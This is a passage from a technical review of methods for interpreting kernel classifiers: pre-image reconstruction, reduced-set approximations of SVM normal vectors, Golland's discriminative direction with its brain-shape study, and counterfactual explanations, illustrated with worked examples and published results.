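Ji's decibel figures are hard to interpret. On clean handwritten digits with a Gaussian kernel, going from 20 to 220 components lowered the iteration's signal-to-noise ratio from 29.2 to 20.4 decibels but raised its correlation from 0.80 to 0.98. A few almost perfect reconstructions can dominate an average in decibels, which may explain the contradiction. The significance test also treats the 48 combinations as independent, although many share images. The lead in correlation is harder to dismiss and suggests that the ranking depends on the settings.

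### Random features for large data sets

Exact kernel PCA requires too much computation for tens of thousands of inputs. Random Fourier features replace the infinite-dimensional feature space of a Gaussian kernel with a finite list of cosines with random frequencies. The inner product of two such lists approximates the kernel, so w becomes a vector with one weight per cosine.

Tiddeman and Robinson (2023), in *Pre-image Calculation for Random Fourier Feature Kernel Machines*, proposed mapping these features back to the inputs either by fitting a linear ridge regression or by adding features that make the map invertible. N'konzi and Klus derived a version of their decoder for random features and found that it has nearly the same form as the linear regression, except that it fixes the constant term at the training mean. Their version also doesn't need a second pass through the data.

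They tested these methods with 2,000 random features and 100 components on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs. The table gives mean squared errors. Tiddeman and Robinson's regression had the same errors as the decoder in every row.

| Data | Bandwidth c | Learned regression | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
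| MNIST | 200 | 0.032 | 0.0076 |
| MNIST | 800 | 0.0052 | 0.0063 |
| MNIST | 3,200 | 0.0047 | 0.0062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.086 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 0.010 | 0.0090 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |

The learned regression is competitive only with the wider kernels. This limits its use for classifiers, since the user must keep the bandwidth the classifier was trained with. On MNIST, the learned regression took 27 to 35 seconds, Tiddeman and Robinson's regression took 9 to 11, and the decoder took 3 to 7.

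### Adversarial networks

Czaja and Ji (2026), in *Comparative Analysis in Pre-image Algorithms of Kernel PCA*, replace the regression with a neural network. A generator turns kernel PCA coordinates into a picture, and a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. In the training detailed in Ji's dissertation, the generator's loss has two parts: the squared difference from the correct clean image, and a penalty when the second network classifies the picture as generated.

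Czaja and Ji trained two versions. They report that one, WGAN-KPCAnet, reconstructs images better than the classical methods and is robust to noise. Its second network gives each image an unrestricted score instead of a probability of being real, which makes training more stable.

Realistic output is useful for denoising but risky for interpreting a classifier. The penalty pushes the generator toward realistic digits, so it may produce one from w even if w resembles no digit. A convincing picture is then weak evidence about the classifier, and the user should at least compute the picture's captured fraction.

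### What these methods return for the normal vector

The decoder's answer for w follows from the reproducing property in one line. This is a derivation from N'konzi and Klus's formula, not a result of theirs:

⟨w, πⱼ⟩ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ ⟨φ(xᵢ), πⱼ⟩ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is variable j of training input i. For all variables together, the decoder's linear term turns w into the vector

v = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

The decoder uses centered inputs, but the dual constraint Σαᵢyᵢ = 0 makes the mean cancel. For Gaussian kernels, the result follows from the approximation argument. If only some of the components are kept, the decoder receives only the part of w that those components contain. The closed form with η = 0 also gives v, since it replaces every image with its input.

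In the four-point example, all coefficients are 1/8, so

v = ⅛[(1, 1) + (−1, −1) − (1, −1) − (−1, 1)] = (0, 0)

The classifier separates the classes perfectly, but its v is zero. If the inputs were pictures, v would be blank.

This happens because v measures only a difference between averages. The coefficients of the two classes have the same total, so v is that total times the difference between the weighted averages of the positive and the negative support vectors. In the four-point example, both averages are at the origin, so v is zero. With a quadratic kernel, v gives only the linear terms of f, and the four-point classifier has none.

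The nested circles have the same problem. If the points are evenly spaced on both circles, symmetry makes v zero for a classifier that separates the inner circle from the outer one, even though the decoder reconstructs individual points well. Low reconstruction error on the data therefore doesn't guarantee a useful answer for w.

When the classes have different averages, the direction of v is informative. With a linear kernel, v equals w, and with a very wide Gaussian kernel, v points toward the input that a search would find. The length of v is less meaningful. In the two-point example, v is 2.31, where the score has fallen to 0.48, and this input captures only 10% of ‖w‖². Dividing w by its length first gives 1.52, which captures 40%. The best possible input, 1.20, captures 46%.

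The length of w matters even more for the learned regression. To apply it, we need the kernel PCA coordinates of w, which are the sums of the support vectors' coordinates with weights αᵢyᵢ. In the two-point example, w has coordinate 1.52, while the two training images have coordinates of ±0.66. With a Gaussian regression kernel of the same bandwidth and no penalty, the learned map returns these inputs:

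| Length of the target | Input returned |
|---|---|
| 1 (w divided by its length) | 1.19 |
| 1.52 (w itself) | 1.03 |
| 4.56 (w multiplied by 3) | 0.0008 |

All three targets point in the same direction in feature space. The answer for the longest one is almost on the decision boundary because the regression's Gaussian functions are nearly zero that far from the training data. A real classifier can easily have a long w: with 100 support vectors, coefficients of 1 and nearly orthogonal images, its length is about 10, while every image has length 1. The learned map would then return almost exactly the zero input, whatever the classifier had learned. Rescaling w to length 1 prevents this, but it doesn't bring w close to any training image.

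The distance method has a different difficulty. With a Gaussian kernel and w rescaled to length 1, the conversion from feature space to input space becomes

dᵢ² = c ln[‖w‖/(f(xᵢ) − b)]

This has a real value only for training inputs that score above b, so only those inputs can serve as neighbors. In the two-point example, the only such input is x = 1, so the method returns it. If all the neighbors lie on the margin line, they have equal scores and therefore equal distances dᵢ. The method then returns the point equidistant from them, regardless of the bandwidth or the coefficients.

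For the four-point data with a Gaussian kernel, the closed form, the decoder and the learned regression with a Gaussian second kernel all return the origin. The distance method does too if it uses the two positive inputs as neighbors. Each class is symmetric about the origin, so a method that treats z and −z alike and gives only one answer must return the origin, the only point that is its own mirror image. The origin lies on the decision boundary. A search can avoid returning it only by starting on one side, and its result then represents only that side.

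### Choosing a method

The last column of the table assumes that the user has trained a classifier and wants an input to represent its normal vector.

| Method | Kernel | Data | Best use | Result for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance constraints | Gaussian and others that depend only on distance; odd-degree polynomial | Vectors, with training inputs near the answer | Denoising when the fixed-point iteration is unstable | A point near the highest-scoring inputs; can fall between separate groups |
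| Closed form | Any with an invertible kernel matrix | Vectors with little noise | Fast reconstruction | v, when η = 0 |
| Learned regression | Wide Gaussian or polynomial; others need a suitable second kernel | Vectors, or strings of known length | Accurate reconstruction of clean data | Unreliable; depends strongly on the length of w |
| Decoder | Linear, or polynomial with a linear term; Gaussian without the error bound | Vectors, including large data sets with random features | Fast reconstruction with many kernels | v, a direction that can be zero |
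| Adversarial network | Any that suits kernel PCA | Large collections of images | Realistic denoised pictures | Possibly a realistic picture unrelated to w |

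## Representing the hyperplane by a small set of inputs

When one input captures too little of w, a user can add more. Burges, in *Method and apparatus for improving the efficiency of support vector machines*, a patent filed in 1997, replaces w with a short weighted sum of images:

w ≈ ŵ = β₁φ(z₁) + β₂φ(z₂) + … + βₘφ(zₘ)

The inputs z₁, …, zₘ form a reduced set. They don't have to be training inputs, and their weights can be positive or negative. Burges introduced the idea in 1996 to speed up classification, because a support vector machine compares every new input with all of its support vectors. A reduced set also helps with interpretation, because a user may have 20 inputs to look at instead of 5,000.

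### Fitting the inputs one at a time

The procedure builds the set step by step and then adjusts it as a whole.

1. Search for the input z₁ and weight β₁ that bring β₁φ(z₁) closest to w. Burges runs ten searches from random starting points and keeps the best result.
2. Subtract β₁φ(z₁) from w. The remainder is again a weighted sum of images, so the same search finds z₂.
3. Keep the inputs fixed and recompute all the weights together.
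4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is large enough.
5. Adjust all the inputs and weights together. In Burges's experiments, this often halved the remaining squared distance to w.

Each search begins with the weight fixed at +1 or −1 and moves only the input. If the weight reached 0, moving the input would not change the distance, so the search would have no gradient to follow.

Step 3 only requires solving m linear equations, one for each input zⱼ:

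Σₗ k(zⱼ, zₗ) βₗ = f(zⱼ) − b

The left side is the short classifier's score at zⱼ minus b, so after this step both classifiers give every chosen input the same score. The fraction captured by the whole set is then Σⱼ βⱼ(f(zⱼ) − b)/‖w‖².

In the two-point example, the first search can end at 1.20, which captures 46% of ‖w‖². The input that best fits the remainder is −1.09. With recomputed weights of 1.11 and −1.10, the two inputs capture 98%. The final adjustment moves the inputs to 1 and −1, which capture all of ‖w‖². If the first search had ended at −1.20, which is equally good, the second input would have been 1.09. The set therefore depends on the order in which the inputs are fitted, until the final adjustment.

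The captured fraction also gives a stopping rule. For a Gaussian kernel, the earlier limit on the change in any score, ‖w‖√(1 − captured fraction), also holds for a set of inputs. To keep every score within ε of the original, it is enough to add inputs until the captured fraction reaches 1 − ε²/‖w‖². For the two inputs that capture 98%, the limit is 0.20, compared with 1.12 for the best single input, so both training inputs are certain to keep their labels. The required fraction rises with ‖w‖. If ‖w‖² is 100, keeping scores within 1 of the original requires 99%.

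### The exact solution for quadratic kernels

With the kernel (x·x′)², a user can find the best set without any search. As before, φ(x) is xxᵀ and w is the matrix A = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, which is a sum over its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d, scaled to length 1, and their eigenvalues:

A = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λ_d u_d u_dᵀ = λ₁φ(u₁) + … + λ_d φ(u_d)

The eigenvectors therefore form a reduced set, with the eigenvalues as weights. Burges shows that taking them in decreasing order of absolute eigenvalue gives the best approximation for each set size. The first m capture (λ₁² + … + λₘ²)/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) of ‖w‖², so d inputs are enough to represent w exactly, however many support vectors there are.

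Trained with this kernel, the four-point classifier is again f(x) = x₁x₂. Its A has the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, and the two terms give

½[(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ½[(x₁ − x₂)/√2]² = x₁x₂

Each input accounts for half of ‖w‖², and together they reproduce the classifier exactly. Their lengths are arbitrary, since (1, 1) with weight 1/4 contributes the same vector to w as (1, 1)/√2 with weight 1/2.

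Burges tested the solution on ten quadratic classifiers, one for each digit, trained on the USPS scans. The classifiers had 3,266 support vectors in total. Reduced sets totaling 150 inputs kept each classifier within one test error of its original.

*Optimal Reduced-Set Vectors for Support Vector Machines with a Quadratic Kernel* (Thies and Weber, 2004) extends the method to kernels with a constant term, such as (1 + x·x′)². Giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 turns this kernel into the square of an ordinary inner product, so the eigenvectors again give the solution. To recover an input, we divide an eigenvector by its extra coordinate. If that coordinate is 0.01, the other coordinates grow a hundredfold, so the input may be far from the data.

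In the four-point example, the two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2, with the extra coordinate first. It is 0 in both, so neither corresponds to a finite input. We can only approach them with long inputs in the same directions. Using (s, s) and (s, −s) with weights 1/(4s²) and −1/(4s²) gives

f̂(x) = x₁x₂ + x₂/s

The unwanted term x₂/s disappears only as s goes to infinity. With the best weights, the pair captures s²/(1 + s²) of ‖w‖², which is 50% at the training points (s = 1), 90% at s = 3 and 99% at s = 10. Thies and Weber call their solution the best possible for a given number of vectors, but no best pair exists here, because increasing s always improves the match. An exact match requires at least four finite inputs, as many as the original classifier has.

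### Selecting or merging support vectors

A user can choose a few existing inputs instead of constructing new ones. *Fast Binary and Multi-Output Reduced Set Selection* (Weston and Bakır, 2004) uses the same step-by-step procedure but tests only training inputs. Each round adds the input that captures the most of the remainder and then recomputes the weights. Testing about 60 random candidates instead of all of them is usually enough, because it gives a 95% chance of including one of the best 5%.

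Weston and Bakır describe selection as faster and more stable than construction, but usually less compact. In the two-point example, the best single training input captures 43%, slightly less than the constructed input 1.20. But with two inputs, selection finds the exact answer, while construction needs the final adjustment to reach it. A selected input is also a real example, which a user can look up in the original data.

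With a Gaussian kernel, no set of inputs smaller than the set of support vectors can reproduce w exactly, because Gaussian functions with different centers are linearly independent. A much smaller set can still approximate w when many support vectors are nearly redundant. This is common in noisy data, since every misclassified training input becomes a support vector. In one of Weston and Bakır's tests, with a linear kernel and ten variables, the number of support vectors grew in proportion to the training set, but ten inputs were always enough to represent w.

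Nguyen and Ho (2005), in *An Efficient Method for Simplifying Support Vector Machines*, start from the full set of support vectors and merge them in pairs. For a Gaussian kernel, the steps are:

1. Find the two closest support vectors of the same class, xᵢ and xⱼ.
2. Replace them with the point z on the line segment between them where αᵢk(z, xᵢ) + αⱼk(z, xⱼ) is largest. This largest value, with the sign of the class, becomes the weight of z.
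3. Repeat until the next merge would change the score of an original support vector by more than a chosen threshold.
4. Recompute all the weights, and optionally adjust all the inputs and weights together.

Finding z means maximizing a function of one variable, which is much easier than searching all possible inputs. This function can have more than one peak, although Nguyen and Ho state that it has only one. If the coefficients are equal and the inputs are more than √(2c) apart, the midpoint is a low point between two peaks. Merging the closest pairs first makes this case less likely.

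Merging can also destroy a classifier. For the four-point data with a Gaussian kernel and c > 4, both classes merge to the origin, where their weights cancel out. Any threshold below 1 in step 3 would prevent this, because the first merge lowers the score of the two positive inputs from 1 to 0.

### How small the sets can be

*Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, by Burges and Schölkopf, applies the original method to larger classifiers of handwritten digits. Jung and Kim (2013), in *Support Vector Number Reduction*, tested it on driver-assistance tasks, adding one input at a time without the final adjustment of all inputs. The table compares their results with those of Burges and of Nguyen and Ho. For digits, the counts are totals over ten classifiers.

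| Task | Source | Support vectors | Reduced set | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS digits, cubic kernel | Burges | 3,289 | 329 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| NIST digits, degree-5 kernel | Burges and Schölkopf | 44,444 | 890 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| USPS digits, Gaussian kernel | Nguyen and Ho | 5,041 | 502 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Pedestrians, edge directions | Jung and Kim | 4,947 | 21 | 6.45% | 6.45% |
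| Pedestrians, texture filters | Jung and Kim | 3,253 | about 249 | 10.26% | 10.26% |
| Lights at night | Jung and Kim | 8,301 | about 2,050 | 26.67% | 26.67% |

Jung and Kim cut the number of support vectors in the pedestrian detector in the fourth row by more than 99.5% without reducing its accuracy. They trained the detector on 29,400 small images and tested it on 19,600 others. They tried set sizes from 1 to 339 and averaged ten runs for each. In their tests, constructing inputs also worked better than removing support vectors one at a time or retraining without the misclassified examples.

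Compression varied widely between tasks, from 0.42% of the support vectors for this detector to 24.7% for the classifier of lights. Compression doesn't seem to depend on accuracy. When Jung and Kim trained the detector on a third of the data, its accuracy fell to 81.84%, but it remained about as compressible. They conclude that the characteristics of the problem, such as the features used, matter more.

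Two detectors that each misclassify 6.45% of the images could still disagree on as many as 12.9% of them, so someone who wants to explain the original detector should measure how often the two agree. Each of the 21 inputs is also a list of 3,960 measurements of edge directions rather than a picture, so inspecting them visually would take another reconstruction step.

Burges and Schölkopf's result shows that an approximation can classify accurately without being close to w. For the first five digits, their method reduced the squared distance to w by an average factor of only 2.4. If the starting squared distance was ‖w‖², the sets captured about 58% of it, which is far too little for a useful guarantee. Part of the good accuracy came from choosing a new value of b on the training data, which cut the test errors for the digit 1 from 24 to 12. The combined error rate also hides changes in individual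 classifiers, such as the one for the digit 7, which made 57 errors instead of 39.

### Learning the inputs during training

A different approach is to train a classifier that uses few inputs from the start. Keerthi, Chapelle and DeCoste (2006) report in *Building Support Vector Machines with Reduced Classifier Complexity* that such a classifier usually needs far fewer terms than a support vector machine of similar accuracy has support vectors. *Compressed Support Vector Machines* (2015) instead starts from a trained classifier and learns artificial support vectors that match its boundary. This method is a rediscovery of the reduced set, which the paper credits Burges and Schölkopf with inventing much earlier.

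*Learning primal-dual sparse kernel machines* (Huusari, Bhadra and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns the inputs and their weights directly from the labels. The user chooses the number of inputs. The method then alternates between updating the weights and moving the inputs to reduce the classification loss. An optional penalty sets many variables in each input to zero, which makes them easier to read.

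The table compares the method with an ordinary support vector machine on four small data sets, using Gaussian kernels. It gives test accuracy, with the number of support vectors in parentheses.

| Data | 1 learned input | 5 learned inputs | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% (67) |
| Diabetes | 89.1% | 87.5% | 91.2% (98) |
| Radar signals | 86.6% | 88.9% | 90.6% (65) |
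| Biodegradable chemicals | 65.6% | 83.0% | 83.9% (187) |

A single input can represent the hyperplane because Huusari and colleagues rescale the kernel to run from −1 to 1. The boundary is then a sphere around that input, with one class inside and the other outside. One input was nearly enough to classify the breast cancer data, but on the chemical data it did little better than always predicting the more common class.

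The learned inputs completely describe the classifier they belong to, with no approximation error. But that classifier is new, so the inputs do not explain one already in use.

### Are the inputs class prototypes?

In a later version of their work, *A Bottom-Up Method for Simplifying Support Vector Solutions*, Nguyen and Ho describe each merged input as representing several nearby support vectors of the same class. In the 2005 paper, they displayed 270 inputs from ten digit classifiers and found that the inputs kept the shapes of digits.

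The claim is most plausible for merging, because a merged input lies between members of one class. But support vectors are mostly inputs near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so their average represents the edge of a class better than its center. The final adjustment can also move the inputs anywhere, and small sets depend on it for much of their accuracy. With 246 inputs for USPS digits, the adjustment reduced Nguyen and Ho's error rate from 7.2% to 5.0%.

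When inputs are fitted one at a time, the sign of an input's weight does not identify its class. Suppose we add a third input to 1.20 and −1.09 in the two-point example, before the final adjustment. The remainder is largest near x = 2.2, where the first bump is too high, so the third input goes there with a weight of about −0.18 to correct the excess. But the original classifier scores this input at 0.56, well inside the positive class.

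A set can also reproduce a classifier exactly without containing anything typical. With the kernel (x·x′)², the inputs (s, 1/s) and (s, −1/s) with weights 1/4 and −1/4 give

¼(sx₁ + x₂/s)² − ¼(sx₁ − x₂/s)² = x₁x₂

for every s except 0. With s = 1, they are two of the training inputs. With s = 10, they are (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which are nowhere near the data and almost identical to each other. Alone, each of these captures only 0.02% of ‖w‖², but together they capture all of it. A user can detect such cancellation by comparing βⱼ²k(zⱼ, zⱼ), the squared length of each term, with ‖w‖². Here it is about 625, while ‖w‖² is 0.5.

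Experiments with learned inputs also suggest that finding good prototypes and classifying well are different goals. Huusari and colleagues compared their learned inputs with examples chosen by MMD-critic, a method for finding prototypes of the data. With five of each, classifiers using the learned inputs were more accurate on all four data sets, by 4 to 22 percentage points. On handwritten digits, a classifier with ten learned inputs was only about 80% accurate, but they found the inputs easy to read as prototypes of the ten digits. Separate classifiers for each pair of digits, with two inputs each, reached about 90%, and their inputs showed what distinguishes the two digits.

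Reduced sets are still useful for explaining how the classifier computes its scores. A user can add inputs to a reduced set until the error is acceptable, whereas the error of the best single pre-image cannot be reduced. The score of any input x is then approximately a short sum of terms βⱼk(x, zⱼ), with a known bound on the error, and the user can see which terms decided the label of x. The terms only have this meaning as part of the sum, so a user should show the whole set with its weights, not just the inputs that look most like members of a class.

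## Finding the change that moves an input across the boundary

A reduced set describes a classifier as a whole. To find what would change the label of a single input, such as one patient's scan, a user can look for the small step whose image in feature space aligns most closely with w, or search for the nearest input with the other label. The two methods can give quite different answers.

### The step that follows the normal vector most closely

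Golland considers a small step dx, which moves the image by dz = φ(x + dx) − φ(x). For small steps,

‖dz‖² = dxᵀ H(x) dx and ⟨dz, w⟩ = ∇f(x) dx

Here H(x) is the matrix with entries ∂²k(u, v)/∂uᵢ∂vⱼ at u = v = x, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of f, written as a row. The part of the movement along w has squared length ⟨dz, w⟩²/‖w‖². Subtracting it from ‖dz‖² leaves the squared length of the sideways part:

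E(dx) = dxᵀ [H(x) − ∇f(x)ᵀ∇f(x)/‖w‖²] dx

For a step of fixed length, E is smallest along the bracketed matrix's eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Golland calls this the discriminative direction. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the user picks the sign that lowers f for a positive input and raises it for a negative one.

With a linear kernel, H is the identity matrix, and with a Gaussian kernel it is the identity times 2/c. In both cases, steps of equal length move the image equally far, whatever their direction. The step with the least sideways movement is therefore the one that moves the image farthest along w, and it follows the gradient. Polynomial kernels of degree 2 or higher generally require solving the eigenvector problem at each input.

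In the four-point example, w involves only the feature-space coordinate √2 x₁x₂, so any change in the other coordinates is sideways movement. Of these other coordinates, x₁ affects only x₁² and √2 x₁, and x₂ affects only x₂² and √2 x₂. The bracketed matrix is therefore diagonal, with entries 2 + 4x₁² and 2 + 4x₂². At the input (2, 1), the matrix is diag(18, 6), the discriminative direction is (0, 1), and the gradient is (1, 2).

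At the training input (1, 1), both entries are 6. Every direction has the same E, so the criterion doesn't favor any of them. This includes (1, −1), along which f doesn't change to first order.

### Why little sideways movement is not enough

The tie at (1, 1) suggests a more general problem. Suppose the data contain a third variable that the kernel ignores. Changing that variable does not move the image, so f stays the same, yet E is 0, the best possible score.

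A milder version can easily occur in practice. Many users divide each variable by its standard deviation before applying a Gaussian kernel. If they then compute the discriminative direction in the original units, the entry in H for a variable with a standard deviation of 100 is a ten-thousandth of the entry for a variable with a standard deviation of 1. The criterion will tend to choose the variable with the larger standard deviation because changing it by one unit barely moves the image, whether or not it affects the label.

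Maximizing the share of the movement that lies along w avoids this. The share is

(∇f dx)² / (‖w‖² dxᵀ H dx)

and it is largest for dx proportional to H⁻¹∇fᵀ. Golland compares the discriminative direction to the natural gradient, a method that finds the fastest change in a function when something other than ordinary distance measures the steps. H⁻¹∇fᵀ is the natural gradient for distances between images. It describes the same change in any units, and a direction that leaves f unchanged has a share of 0. If the kernel ignores a variable completely, H has no inverse and the user has to leave that variable out.

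The table compares three directions at (2, 1). The last column gives the distance to the boundary in a straight line along each direction.

| Direction | Chosen for | Sideways movement E, unit step | Share along w | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Least sideways movement | 6.0 | 57% | 1.00 |
| (1, 2), the gradient | Fastest change in f | 8.4 | 54% | 1.12 |
| (1, 6), from H⁻¹∇fᵀ | Largest share along w | 6.3 | 59% | 1.01 |

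In a later paper, *Detection and Analysis of Statistical Differences in Anatomical Shape*, Golland, Grimson and colleagues (2005) note that other measures, such as the length of the movement along w, may suit other applications. For steps of a fixed length, that measure gives the gradient.

All three directions coincide for a Gaussian kernel if the variables have the same units as in the kernel. The share along w is then c‖∇f‖²/(2‖w‖²), which a user can report next to the picture. Even the best available direction can match w poorly. In the two-point example, the share is 85% on the boundary but 4% at the training input x = 1, where f is close to its peak.

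Golland recommends computing the direction at support vectors, because they lie near the other class, and giving more weight to those with large gradients. For a support vector on the margin, 1/‖∇f‖ is a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary. But the estimate can be far off when f curves. At x = 1 in the two-point example, it is 3.2, while the true distance is 1.

Golland also compared linear, quadratic and Gaussian classifiers trained on the same two clusters of points. Where there were enough data near the boundary, all three gave similar directions. Elsewhere the kernel largely determined where the boundary ran, and the directions differed. Repeating the calculation with a second kernel is therefore an easy way to check which directions the data support.

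### The hippocampus study

The 2005 paper gives the fullest account of Golland's schizophrenia study, which compared brain scans of 15 patients and 15 matched controls. Golland and colleagues started from hand-drawn outlines of the hippocampus and neighboring amygdala in each scan. They aligned the shapes and scaled them to the same volume so that the classifier could not rely on size. They then represented each shape as a distance map, which records the distance from each point on a three-dimensional grid to the shape's surface, with opposite signs inside and outside.

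A Gaussian classifier trained on these maps gives a gradient with one number per grid point. Changing a distance map along this gradient generally produces a result that is not the distance map of any shape. This is a second pre-image problem, between distance maps and surfaces. Golland and colleagues solved it by least squares, looking for the small movement of the surface that best reproduces the change. In their approximation, each surface point moves by the average change over the grid points nearest to it.

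The first test of the system used 30 artificial ellipsoids, 10 of which had a bump on one side. The computed deformation was confined to the area of the bump. But this result came from a linear classifier, so it tests the conversion to surfaces rather than the method for kernels.

On the right side of the brain, the main difference was that the structure's rounded front end was tucked in more in controls than in patients. Near one support vector, the tail also seemed thinner in patients. On the left side, the tail was more folded in controls. The pictures show where the surface moves and in which direction, but according to *Mbirn*, NA-MIC's web page on the software, they don't show how far.

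In the 2001 paper, Golland reports that the first five support vectors in each group gave almost identical deformations, with opposite signs in the two groups. All the deformations come from one function, f, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The gradient of a smooth f changes slowly between similar shapes, so similar shapes give similar deformations. The signs are opposite because the method moves each example toward the other class.

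The classifier's accuracy on new cases is better evidence. Golland and colleagues trained it on 29 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each person had been left out once. The table shows the percentage classified correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Structure | Volume only | Shape, linear classifier | Shape, Gaussian classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60.0 ± 17.5 | 53.3 ± 17.8 | 76.7 ± 15.1 |
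| Left | 63.3 ± 17.2 | 56.7 ± 17.6 | 70.0 ± 16.3 |

Both shape classifiers labeled all 30 training cases correctly, so we can't use training accuracy to tell which deformations are real. The Gaussian results are above chance, but Golland and colleagues chose the bandwidth that gave the highest accuracy in the same test. They acknowledge that a separate test set would be more principled and that the data set is too small for accurate estimates.

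Their other studies show how fragile such a result can be. For the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain, they reached 73.7 ± 13.9% accuracy with 18 affective disorder patients and 20 controls, and 69.4 ± 15.0% with 16 schizophrenia patients and 20 controls. They treated the schizophrenia result as showing no reliable difference, although it was almost the same as the 70.0 ± 16.3% for the left hippocampus. One reason they treated these two results differently was that accuracy in the corpus callosum study depended much more on the kernel settings.

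Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, propose a more formal test. The user shuffles the labels of the scans, trains and tests the classifier again, and repeats this many times. The share of shuffles that match or beat the original accuracy estimates how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high. The user also has to choose the bandwidth again after each shuffle, so that the test accounts for that choice. Golland et al. (2005), in a later paper with the same title, study the procedure on simulated data, brain scans and measurements of gene activity.

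A significant result means the classifier can tell the groups apart. It doesn't confirm the location of the deformation, since two classifiers with the same accuracy can have different gradients. More direct support for the location comes from describing the same shapes in a different way, by warping a template to fit each one. Golland and colleagues report that this description raised accuracy by about 15% and gave very similar deformations.

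### From a small step to a crossing

The discriminative direction describes an infinitely small change, and following it may never change the label. In the four-point example, a user who starts at (1, 1) and moves against the gradient goes straight toward the origin. The score at each point (t, t) on this line is t², so it falls to 0 at the origin and then rises again. The label never changes, although lowering either variable alone by more than 1 unit would change it.

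With a Gaussian kernel, following the direction that lowers f can fail in another way. In the two-point example, f peaks at x = 1.20 and falls on both sides. At x = 2, the direction that lowers f points right, away from the boundary, and f approaches 0 along it without ever reaching it.

To change an input's label, it is safer to search explicitly for a point on the other side of the boundary. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to an input that gives it a chosen different label. If size is measured by ordinary distance, the task is to find the nearest point on the boundary and then go very slightly beyond it. Many methods replace the requirement of a new label with a penalty for the wrong one, then minimize the sum of the penalty and the size of the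 change.

For a quadratic kernel, we can find the nearest boundary point exactly. The decision function is f(x) = xᵀAx + 2v·x + b, and the nearest boundary point z satisfies

(I + μA) z = x − μv

for some number μ, where I is the identity matrix. The user adjusts μ until f(z) = 0. If I + μA has no negative eigenvalue, no other boundary point is closer. In the four-point example, starting from (2, 1), μ = 1 gives (2, 0), which passes the test. The value μ = 4 gives (0, 1), which is also on the boundary but fails the test, and it is indeed twice as far away. From (1, 1) there are two equally near points, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

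Other kernels rarely allow such a test. Artelt and colleagues review results showing that finding the best counterfactual is computationally hard for ensembles of models and for most single models, with exceptions such as decision trees. Almost all of these results assume yes-or-no variables, so they don't establish whether the problem is hard for a Gaussian kernel with continuous inputs. But Artelt and colleagues also note that existing methods usually return a valid counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

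*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that every input closer to the original input than the nearest counterfactual must share the original's label. A counterfactual that is merely valid tells a user only the label of that one point.

With a Gaussian kernel, a simple calculation gives a partial guarantee. The image φ(x) is |f(x)|/‖w‖ from the hyperplane, and the image of any boundary point lies on the hyperplane. Converting this distance to input space shows that every boundary point is at least

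√(−c ln(1 − f(x)²/(2‖w‖²)))

away from x. At x = 1 in the two-point example, this is 0.70, and the true distance is 1. If a search returns a counterfactual at distance 1.1, the user then knows that the nearest one is between 0.70 and 1.1 away. The limit weakens as w gets longer. With ‖w‖² = 100 and a score of 1, it is only 0.07√c.

Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, instead use optimization to compute lower bounds, with the aim of proving that no small change can flip an input's label. On images of digits and clothing, they proved this for a larger share of the test set than the best earlier method did.

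### Counterfactual searches on trained classifiers

Bisection between inputs of opposite classes gives many boundary points quickly. Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, generate thousands of them and return the one nearest to the input. With 50 variables, generating 100,000 boundary points took 0.9 seconds on a graphics processor.

The nearest point in such a collection may still be much farther from the input than the nearest point on the whole boundary. In the four-point example, bisection between the training inputs finds only (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). For the input (2, 1), the closest of these is 1.41 away, while the true nearest point, (2, 0), is 1 away. The line from an input to its nearest boundary point must be perpendicular to the boundary, and therefore parallel to ∇f at that point. This gives a quick check, which (1, 0) fails. Passing the check doesn't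 prove that a point is nearest, since (0, 1) passes and is 2 away.

Sin and Toutounchian compared their method with DiCE, a software package that looks for varied counterfactuals. For a support vector machine trained on 20 points in two dimensions, the average distance from input to counterfactual was 3.3 with their method and 5.0 with the best of three DiCE methods. The comparison favors their method because it returned one counterfactual per input, while they had DiCE return 100. On a neural network with 20 variables, a gradient search found counterfactuals at an average distance of 0.9, compared with 2.2 for the bisection points. Sin and Toutounchian attribute this gap to sparse boundary points. Such sparsity would affect a kernel classifier in the same way.

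They also tested a support vector machine that predicts heart disease, changing only the continuous measurements, by at most 20%. Here the reported distance is from the changed patient to the boundary, and it was 18.4, compared with 20.2 for the best DiCE method. The changes move patients toward the other label but don't necessarily reach it. Sin and Toutounchian hope to use them for treatment plans, but counterfactuals as usually defined don't model cause and effect, so a change that lowers the predicted risk may not affect the disease.

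Users often need to limit which variables can change. Lash, Lin and colleagues (2017) built such limits into a search with Gaussian support vector machines. The search alters only features that a person can change and assigns a penalty to changing each one.

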